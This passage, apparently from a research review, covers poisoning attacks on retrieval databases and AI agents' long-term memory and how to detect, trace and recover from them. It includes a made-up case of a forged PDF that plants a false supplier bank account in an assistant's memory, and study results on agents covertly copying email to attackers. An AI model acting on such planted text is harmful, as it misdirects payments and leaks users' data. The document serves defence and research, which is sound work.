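Dahal and Xiong did not test RAGDefender, so their figures don't apply to it and their argument applies only partly. Kim and colleagues report the success rate over all poisoned questions. Any successful attacks that the filter caused are therefore already counted in the remaining 2 per cent, so there can't be many. They also count every response that contains the attacker's answer as a success, which is more likely to overstate the remaining danger than to understate it.

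A low attack success rate does not show that an application still answers correctly. With GPT-4o and four poisoned passages for every genuine one, RAGDefender held the attack success rate to 3 per cent, but the model gave the correct answer 73 per cent of the time. At least 24 per cent of responses therefore contained neither the correct answer nor the attacker's. The model would have missed some of those questions anyway.

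The number of planted passages affects the two papers' detection methods in opposite ways. Dahal and Xiong tested detectors that look for an unusual spread in the search scores, such as one passage scoring far above the others. Two of these caught 59 of 60 successful attacks with one planted passage but none of 96 with five, presumably because five high scores leave no gap. RAGDefender looks for groups of similar passages, so it has more evidence when there are many. A developer should test any filter with one planted passage as well as several.

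### Before the model acts

The last chance to prevent harm is to limit the actions that stored text can trigger. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* describes a scheme in which a memory from an outside source can still inform the model but cannot by itself authorise a purchase, a change of credentials, a destructive operation or another action with outside effects. For those actions, the agent needs approval from another source, such as the user.

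In the paper's tests, the action limit stopped outside memories from authorising any high-risk action, while actions the user had confirmed still went ahead. The limit doesn't depend on anyone recognising the planted text as malicious. With content filtering, attacks still succeeded in 51.8 per cent of cases taken from agents' recorded activity.

The limit depends on accurate provenance, so it fails if a summary has lost its source label. It also adds a confirmation step to routine work, and a user may approve a payment because the assistant shows the account number as if it came from the company's own files. The rules can also have gaps, as Radware showed when it got around OpenAI's limits on combining memory with connectors. Most importantly, many harmful outputs are not actions, so a limit on payments does not stop an assistant from recommending the wrong seller or giving false medical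 advice.

### From a bad answer to the text behind it

Traceback starts with a wrong answer and works back to the stored passage that caused it. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) presents a method that can find the responsible phrase within a passage. This is useful when a planted sentence sits in an otherwise useful passage, because deleting the whole passage would also remove genuine information.

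The method repeatedly hides part of the retrieved text and asks the model the same question. Suppose the question is what the capital of Australia is. One retrieved passage says Canberra, another says that Sydney is the largest city but not the capital, and a planted note says that the capital is Sydney. The model answers "Sydney". The method first hides that word in the highest-ranked passage that contains it and reruns the question. If the answer is still wrong, it hides up to five whole passages, one at a time, and finds that hiding the planted note affects the answer most. It then hides sentences and phrases within the note in the same way, and keeps halving the phrase with the greatest effect until only a short piece remains. If several pieces of text support the error, it can repeat the process up to three times.

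This works only if the application saved the right records when it produced the answer. The log needs:

- the question and the answer
- the list of passages the search returned, with their identifiers and scores
- the passages that went into the context window, which may be fewer
- the full text the model received, with the position of each passage in it

It should also include the model version, because a newer model may not repeat the mistake.

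Cui and Liu tested the method on two question sets, five kinds of poisoning and six models. They scored the marked text by how much of the planted passage it covered and how little else it included, with 1 as a perfect score. Depending on the attack, the average score was 0.86 to 0.98 on Natural Questions and 0.69 to 0.96 on MS MARCO, a harder set of web search questions. Earlier methods that flag whole passages scored at most 0.14 on Natural Questions, partly because they also flag genuine text, which lowers the score. When Cui and Liu adapted those methods to mark phrases, the adapted versions scored 0.31 to 0.82 on four of the models.

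These scores cover only wrong answers that matched a planted one. On MS MARCO, for five of the six models, the researchers could not trace 25 to 48 per cent of answers to any planted one. The accuracy over all suspicious answers would therefore be lower.

*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) measures the influence of individual tokens to detect poisoning. If a few tokens in one passage account for most of the model's preference for its answer, that passage is worth checking.

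Traceback looks for the cause of a particular wrong answer, so it begins only after someone has flagged one. The operator doesn't know in advance which questions the attacker prepared for, and a search through millions of passages for text that influences answers would mostly find genuine passages. Checking whether an answer matches its source text doesn't reveal poisoning either, because correct answers also match their sources. Something outside the system, such as a complaint or a monitoring tool, has to establish that the answer was wrong. Attacks that leave the user satisfied may therefore never be traced.

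Cui and Liu assume that users report problems honestly. A dishonest user could report a true answer as false, and the method might then lead the operator to delete the genuine passage behind it. A person therefore needs to check each report before removing anything.

Finding a poisoned note in an agent's memory may not reveal where the poison came from, because the agent might have written the note weeks earlier from a document it no longer has open. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, recommends recording the query behind each lookup, the memories it returned and their original sources. The log should also link each memory to the answers, tool calls and later memories it influenced. An operator can then follow the links to find everything a poisoned memory affected.

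*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents NeuroTaint, an auditing tool that keeps such links when an agent stores text and retrieves it later. On a benchmark of 400 scenarios that its developers built, NeuroTaint found 93.5 per cent of the existing links, and 92.1 per cent of the links it reported were real. It analyses records after the event, so it helps an investigation but doesn't block an attack in progress.

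Detailed logs contain private conversations and documents, so a company may want to delete them after a month. If a planted memory takes effect after two months, the log of the session in which it was planted will be gone.

### Removing a false supplier record

An invented case shows why finding the planted record is not enough. A company's purchasing assistant has a memory of 400 genuine records, which the company copies in a snapshot every Monday. After the snapshot on 1 June, the following happens:

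1. On 3 June, the assistant reads a forged PDF and saves a false bank account for a paper supplier.
2. On 5 June, it writes a weekly summary that includes the false account and six genuine facts recorded nowhere else.
3. On 9 June, it pays an invoice into the false account and saves a memory of the payment.
4. On 12 June, it saves another memory, which describes that account as the supplier's usual one.
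5. On 19 June, the supplier complains that it has not received the money.

By then the assistant has added 60 records, 56 genuine and four containing the false account. Its search index also keeps a cached copy of the text. An employee finds the record from 3 June and deletes it.

The assistant can still find copies of the false account in the summary, the two later memories and the cached index. *MemoryDojo* found the same kind of copying when agents acted on planted instructions. The assistant may send the next invoice payment to the attacker too, and it now has what looks like a history of successful payments to support doing so.

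| Action | Where the false account remains | Genuine material lost |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the original record | summary, two later memories, index | none |
| Correct every copy and rebuild the index | nowhere, if the search for copies was complete | none, if someone rewrites the summary |
| Restore the 1 June snapshot and rebuild the index | nowhere | 56 records and the six facts in the summary |
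| Wipe the memory and the index | nowhere | 456 records and the six facts in the summary |

Correcting every copy preserves the most information, but it requires good provenance and some judgement. Deleting the memory of the payment would remove the false account, but also a fact the company needs to recover its money. Someone should instead rewrite that memory to say that the payment went to a fraudulent account.

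The company can restore a snapshot without knowing how the falsehood spread because, as Lin and colleagues point out, restoring a whole memory need not rely on links between individual entries. It may also bring back the correct account number if the assistant overwrote it on 3 June. But the company has to know when the attack began, because the snapshot from 8 June already contains the false record and the summary. If the attacker's text goes unnoticed for longer than the company keeps its snapshots, there will be no clean one to restore. Lin and colleagues also note that a restoration can bring back data that a person has asked the company to delete since the snapshot was taken.

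The company could restore the snapshot, read the 60 records added since and put the genuine ones back. That would take perhaps an hour, but it would be impractical for an assistant that saves thousands of notes a day. Wiping everything is fastest and may suit an assistant that remembers only a few preferences, but the purchasing assistant would lose 456 genuine records along with the four bad ones.

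None of these actions removes the forged PDF from the mailbox, so the assistant might read it again and save the same account. The company has to delete or block the source before it cleans the memory. It should keep a copy of the poisoned memory as evidence, stored where the assistant can't read it. After the cleanup, it should ask the assistant for the supplier's account to check that the false one is gone.

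### How completely recovery has worked in tests

Removing the responsible records usually works if investigators already know which ones they are. In the *MemPoison* tests, removing the planted records from the retrieved set made 95.7 per cent of corrupted responses clean for direct attacks, 88.9 per cent for compositional attacks and 92.2 per cent for dormant ones. The researchers knew which records to remove because they had planted them, so a real operator would probably do worse.

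Chen and colleagues gave agents a harder task, cleaning their own memory. They ran 310 cases on 24 combinations of agent, memory system and language model, and the planted text stayed in memory in 84.2 per cent of runs. They then asked the agent in neutral terms to clean up its memory, without identifying the false item. A repair counted only if it removed or neutralised the false content and kept every required genuine memory. The agents succeeded in 56.1 per cent of the poisoned cases.

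Replacing an agent's built-in memory with another memory system changed the repair rate by up to 41.3 percentage points. A developer who compares memory systems only by how well they remember would miss this difference. The test did not cover repairs by a knowledgeable person editing the memory directly, which should be easier than relying on a vague request.

A clean-up helps less when the harmful content has been copied, as it had been in the supplier case. Lin and colleagues describe a study of agents that repeatedly turned their experience into new skills. Removing the harmful original skills recovered little of the lost performance. Also removing everything derived from them recovered more, but not all of it, even though the researchers had a perfect record of which skills came from which.

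Whether a repair works also depends on how much of the memory is poisoned. *MemAudit* (2026) tests a method that removes records with both an unusual influence on the agent's behaviour and an unusual place among the other memories. This stopped the attack when 10 or 15 per cent of the memory was poisoned, but failed at 24 per cent because the remaining poisoned records made each other look normal. The paper suggests restoring an earlier state in such cases. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) proposes another way to repair an agent's memory, but also assumes that only a small fraction of the records are malicious.

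The overall percentage of false records can be misleading. In the supplier case, only four of 460 records are false, less than 1 per cent, but they could be most of what the assistant retrieves when it has to pay that supplier. A method that compares records on the same subject might then classify the false ones as normal.

*memorywire* (2026), a proposed standard format for agents' memory operations, reports a recovery test with 30 planted entries. The score combines the share of poison removed (*E*), the share of useful memory kept (*U*) and resistance to the poison coming back (*R*):

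score = 2*EU* / (*E* + *U*) × *R*

For example, a hypothetical method that removes 90 per cent of the poison, keeps 80 per cent of the useful memory and fully prevents the poison from returning scores 0.85. Doing nothing scores 0 because *E* is 0, and wiping the memory scores 0 because *U* is 0. A set of content detectors from OWASP scored only 0.036. They look for signs of injected commands and leaked secrets, but most of the planted entries were plausible falsehoods. The paper concludes that recovery depends on provenance and rollback.

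No automatic method could remove one class of entry without destroying genuine data. In these entries, the malicious instruction was part of an otherwise true memory from a trusted source, so deleting the entry also deleted the true information. The recovery tool in *memorywire* sets them aside for a person to review. The weekly summary in the supplier case is one such entry, so someone would have to remove the account number by hand and keep the other six facts.

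## How much has this been studied, and what is missing?

Dozens of papers now study the security of agents' memory, most of them from 2026, and research on poisoned retrieval databases goes back further. But nearly all of this work takes place in laboratories. Almost none follows a real application for months or measures how often attackers succeed in practice.

### Who has called the subject neglected

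*Pandora* (2024) presented jailbreaks that arrive through a retrieved document as a new kind of attack, because most jailbreak research had dealt with prompts typed straight into the model. Its claim of novelty was about how a jailbreak reaches the model, not how long it lasts.

*Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, July 2024) reviewed attacks at every stage from training to deployment. Its problems for future work include several attackers poisoning the same dataset and injections that fetch a larger payload, but not attacks that outlast a session. This omission is weak evidence that researchers had neglected such attacks, since ChatGPT's memory feature was only five months old at the time.

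Srivastava and He wrote in December 2025 that work on retrieval poisoning had not considered lasting changes in behaviour caused by long-term memory. That may be true of the retrieval papers they cite, but AgentPoison and the attack by Dong and colleagues had already targeted agents' memory. Srivastava and He claim to be first only in persistent memory attacks that need no trigger.

Brodt and colleagues make the broadest criticism. They cite seven earlier surveys and argue that this literature concentrates on prompt injection and jailbreaking, the first two stages of their kill chain, and neglects what an attacker does next. They think this encourages the belief that a sufficiently accurate filter would solve the problem. But their own table of cases includes many demonstrations of persistence by researchers, so the criticism applies better to surveys than to research as a whole.

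*A Lifecycle Oriented Survey of Emerging Threats and Vulnerabilities* also uses earlier surveys to find gaps, giving priority to vulnerabilities that at least three of four surveys left out. It lists dependency risks in RAG systems among those still insufficiently explored. A topic can be missing from three surveys because nobody has studied it or because the research came out after the surveys did.

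By the middle of 2026, there was enough research that complaints had shifted to what researchers measure. The benchmark *MemPoison* criticises earlier studies for testing mostly single planted records on a narrow range of memory systems. Jing and colleagues ask for work on long sessions and on recovery from persistent compromise. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists retrieval that resists poisoning and verifiable deletion of memories as open problems.

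### What the counts show

In a survey first posted in April 2026 and expanded on 19 November, Lin and colleagues graded 12 other surveys on whether they analyse security across the whole life of a memory, from writing to deletion. None of the five surveys from 2025 did. Of the seven from 2026, two did so explicitly and five in part.

This seems to support what Brodt and colleagues say about the older surveys. But judging by their titles, four of the five 2025 surveys are general accounts of how memory works, so their limited coverage of attacks is not surprising. Lin and colleagues also chose the criteria, and their survey is the only one in the comparison with full marks.

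Their reference list gives a rough measure of growth. In the November version, 14 titles contain both "memory" and "poison", including as parts of longer words such as "MemoryGraft" and "poisoning". One is from 2024, one from 2025 and 12 from 2026.

This count misses the paper by Dong and colleagues, whose title uses "injection", and includes one software release. It covers only what Lin and colleagues cited, and their updates in October and November probably favoured recent work. They screened more than 200 candidates for the original review and kept about 90, but did not archive the exact search terms or cut-off dates, so nobody can repeat their search. Several of them disclose that they helped to develop MemOS, a memory system that the survey examines.

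Relevant studies are no easier to count in commercial databases. As of 9 September 2026, Promptfoo's *Language Model Security Database* held 985 research findings, of which 99 matched a filter for RAG. The filter matches words anywhere in an entry, including the list of affected systems, so some of the 99 may mention retrieval only in passing. It also doesn't show whether a study tested persistence.

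These biases can't easily explain a rise as steep as one title to 12. The claim that there is "little research" is out of date, at least for poisoned memory.

### Planting a text and following it

Many of these papers contain little information about how long a compromise lasts because their tests take place almost immediately after a text is planted, as in the tests of retrieval databases described earlier.

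Chen and colleagues examined whether earlier memory-poisoning tests followed the same malicious content from planting through retrieval to its effect. Most tests simulated or omitted at least one of these steps, or didn't connect it to the others. AgentPoison and MEMFLOW are among the few they credited with following the content through all three. Chen and colleagues separately assessed whether the content entered memory during an ordinary task, which excludes attacks that write directly to the store.

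Some recent work goes further. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) plants a rule in an agent's memory, has the agent answer questions about harmless outside material, and then sends a request meant to trigger the rule. In several of the settings tested, the attack still had a high success rate after five harmless interactions. The paper treats this as a long harmless context, but a regular user might have that many interactions in one morning. *MemoryDojo* follows an agent for much longer, up to 60 sessions, but the sessions are simulated.

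### Where the evidence is strong and where it is missing

The table shows the strongest kind of evidence for each place where an attacker's text can stay. A demonstration shows that something can happen, a benchmark measures it over a set of repeated tests, and field data come from real use. "None found" means no published study turned up, though one may exist.

| Where the text stays | Entry | Duration | Detection | Recovery | Real-world frequency |
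|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval databases | Demonstration | None found | Benchmark | Benchmark (locating the text only) | None found |
| Long-term memory | Benchmark | Benchmark (simulated sessions) | Benchmark | Benchmark | Field data (attempts only) |
| Instruction and configuration files | Demonstration | Demonstration | None found | None found | Field data (attempts only) |
| Model weights | Benchmark | Benchmark (survival of further training) | Benchmark | Benchmark | None found |

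The row for files is the most worrying. The TrapDoor campaign shows that criminals already try to plant text in these files, but research has mostly shown only that such attacks are possible. A developer who finds a poisoned instruction file can delete it, but no published test has measured how often developers notice one or how completely they clean up afterwards.

Laboratory studies have covered compromised model weights most fully, partly because research on poisoned training data began before assistants had memory. The studies that Fendley and colleagues review test whether an attack survives a particular change, such as another round of training, rather than how long it lasts. A backdoor that survives one round of training could still disappear when the company replaces the model three months later.

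A detector with a "benchmark" entry under detection may still fail in a product. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (2026) cites a finding by another researcher, Leong, that detectors which look for suspicious patterns in an agent's behaviour were accurate in offline tests but almost certain to raise a false alarm when ordinary use followed the same pattern. An operator who receives alarms about normal work will probably switch the detector off.

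Researchers have begun to measure how much an agent loses when its memory is cleaned up. Lin and colleagues describe LinEra, a system that makes everything derived from a deleted source unreadable. In a test on ten conversations, deleting 1 per cent of the turns erased 73 per cent of the derived memories if the agent had summarised whole sessions, compared with 3.8 per cent if it had summarised four turns at a time. The agent's score on questions about the conversations fell from 27.8 to 13.8 in the first case and from 31.8 to 30.7 in the second. An agent that summarises a few turns at a time may therefore be much easier to repair, which is more useful for a developer to know than that another attack has a high success rate.

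### Why the results are hard to compare

Even where benchmarks exist, their numbers often measure different things. Lin and colleagues warn that the success rates in their table of six memory attacks are not directly comparable. One of the six, InjecMEM, succeeds in 76.6 per cent of the attempts where the agent retrieves the planted text, but in only 35.6 per cent of all attempts. A reader who compares the first figure with another attack's success rate across all attempts could rank the two attacks wrongly.

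The same term can also refer to different outcomes. For ADAM, an attack that steals private memories, "attack success" means that an attempt recovered at least one record the attacker had not already seen. It does not measure how much of the memory the attacker got.

*ZoneClaw* (2026) tests four memory attacks on an agent that operates a computer, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. In two of them, the agent does something extra, such as secretly copying an email to the attacker, and still completes the user's task. The other two can succeed only if the user's task fails. Attacks from the two groups could therefore have the same success rate but affect the user quite differently.

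The samples in *ZoneClaw* are also small, with 15 trials per setting. One attack succeeded in eight of 15 trials (53 per cent) when the later task ran on a schedule, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 30 to 75 per cent. Even 15 successes out of 15 are compatible with a true rate of about 80 per cent. *ZoneClaw* reports these intervals, which many papers on the subject do not.

Test conditions also differ from real use. Researchers often simulate the sessions and start with an empty memory. Both *MemoryDojo* and the health-record study by Sunil and colleagues found that attacks succeeded less often when the memory already held genuine material, so a high success rate measured with an empty memory may be about right for a new user but far too high for someone who has used the assistant for a year.

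Companies also replace models quickly, so a published rate may describe a product that nobody uses any more. The newer model is not always safer. Verma and colleagues point out that a fix may cover too little, or may stop working in a later version of the model.

Finally, many studies use a language model as a judge. In *MemoryDojo*, the judge decides whether the memory contains an exact copy of the planted text, a reworded version, a fragment or none of it, and the first three count as stored. A team that excluded fragments would report a lower storage rate from the same memories. Judges can also be attacked, as Verma and colleagues note. This matters here because the judge has to read text written to mislead a language model.

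### Why field data are scarce

The best evidence about real attacks is on the servers of the companies that run the assistants. Outside researchers can poison their own accounts but cannot see what other accounts contain. A company could search every account, but it may not want to publish the results, since any attacks it found would alarm customers, and people would question how carefully it had looked if it found none.

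Privacy limits what even a willing company can do. Saved memories can include a person's illnesses, debts and family problems. If a company deletes its logs to protect users, it can no longer tell when an old compromise happened.

Researchers could avoid these obstacles by poisoning live systems, but that would expose other people to false content. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues did not attack commercial research agents. Once researchers put a false statement on the public web, they can't be sure of removing every copy.

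Tests with the operator's consent are easier to defend. Sinha, Grimes and Lucassen (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, argue that teams who test AI systems by simulating attacks should borrow more from conventional security testing, including formal rules of engagement, which set out in advance what the testers may do. Such rules could allow testers to plant harmless text in a company's own database, but they could not authorise experiments on a public website that the company doesn't control.

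### A study that would fill the largest gap

The largest gap is that no study has followed deployed applications for months. Such a study could begin with a random sample of organisations that run assistants or retrieval systems and agree to take part. The researchers would look for text planted by real attackers. They would also plant harmless markers of their own, such as a claim about a made-up product. The markers are useful because the researchers know exactly when each one went in, which is rarely true of a real attack.

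For each planted text, the team would record when it entered, when a session first retrieved it, when someone detected it, when the operator removed it and when a session last retrieved it. They would also record every change of model, memory software and index.

Suppose an assistant saves a planted text on 3 March and the operator deletes it on 5 June, but a session on 19 June retrieves a summary that repeats it. A research team that stopped counting at the deletion would record a lifetime of 94 days, although its content stayed available for at least 108. Some texts will still be in place when the study ends. The team should count these as lasting at least until then, because leaving them out would make planted texts look shorter-lived than they are.

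A harmless marker shows how long the application stores and retrieves a text, but not whether the model would follow a harmful instruction. The researchers could test whether it would in a private copy of the application with its outside connections switched off. For comparison, they would also need a second copy that never received the planted text. AfterDeleteBench, a test of deleted memories that Lin and colleagues describe, uses a similar control.

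Researchers should follow repaired systems through later updates, as Lin and colleagues propose, to see whether the fault returns and whether permitted work resumes. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* recommends that users and auditors be able to see what an application has stored, why it stored it, when it expires and which tasks may use it. These features would help ordinary users and also give researchers many of the dates they need without special software.

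A single scan of many applications would take less work but would be misleading, because it mostly catches long-lasting compromises. If ten applications were each compromised for one day of a 100-day period and ten others for the whole period, a scan on a random day would find all ten long compromises but, on average, only 0.1 of the short ones. Anyone who relied on that scan would conclude that nearly every compromise lasts for months.

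### How large the sample would have to be

A small study that finds nothing would not show that persistent attacks are rare. If a share *p* of all deployments is compromised, the chance that 100 independently sampled deployments include no compromised one is (1 − *p*)^100. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean sample at 95 per cent confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03, or about 3 per cent.

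If a sample of 1,000 accounts contained no poisoned ones, the upper limit on the share of poisoned accounts would fall to about 0.3 per cent. In a product with 100 million users, up to about 300,000 accounts could still be poisoned.

Both limits hold only if the researchers would recognise every compromise. If they would detect only half, the true rate could be as high as about 6 per cent even when a sample of 100 appears clean. The deployments sampled must also be independent of one another. One hundred employees who share a company database are closer to one deployment than to 100, because a single planted document could affect all of them.

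Large samples bring the opposite problem, too many false alarms. Suppose 100 of a million accounts are compromised, and a detector catches 95 per cent of these but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the clean ones. It would flag 95 compromised accounts and about 10,000 clean ones. Someone would then have to read private notes from all of the flagged accounts to find the 95 compromised ones.
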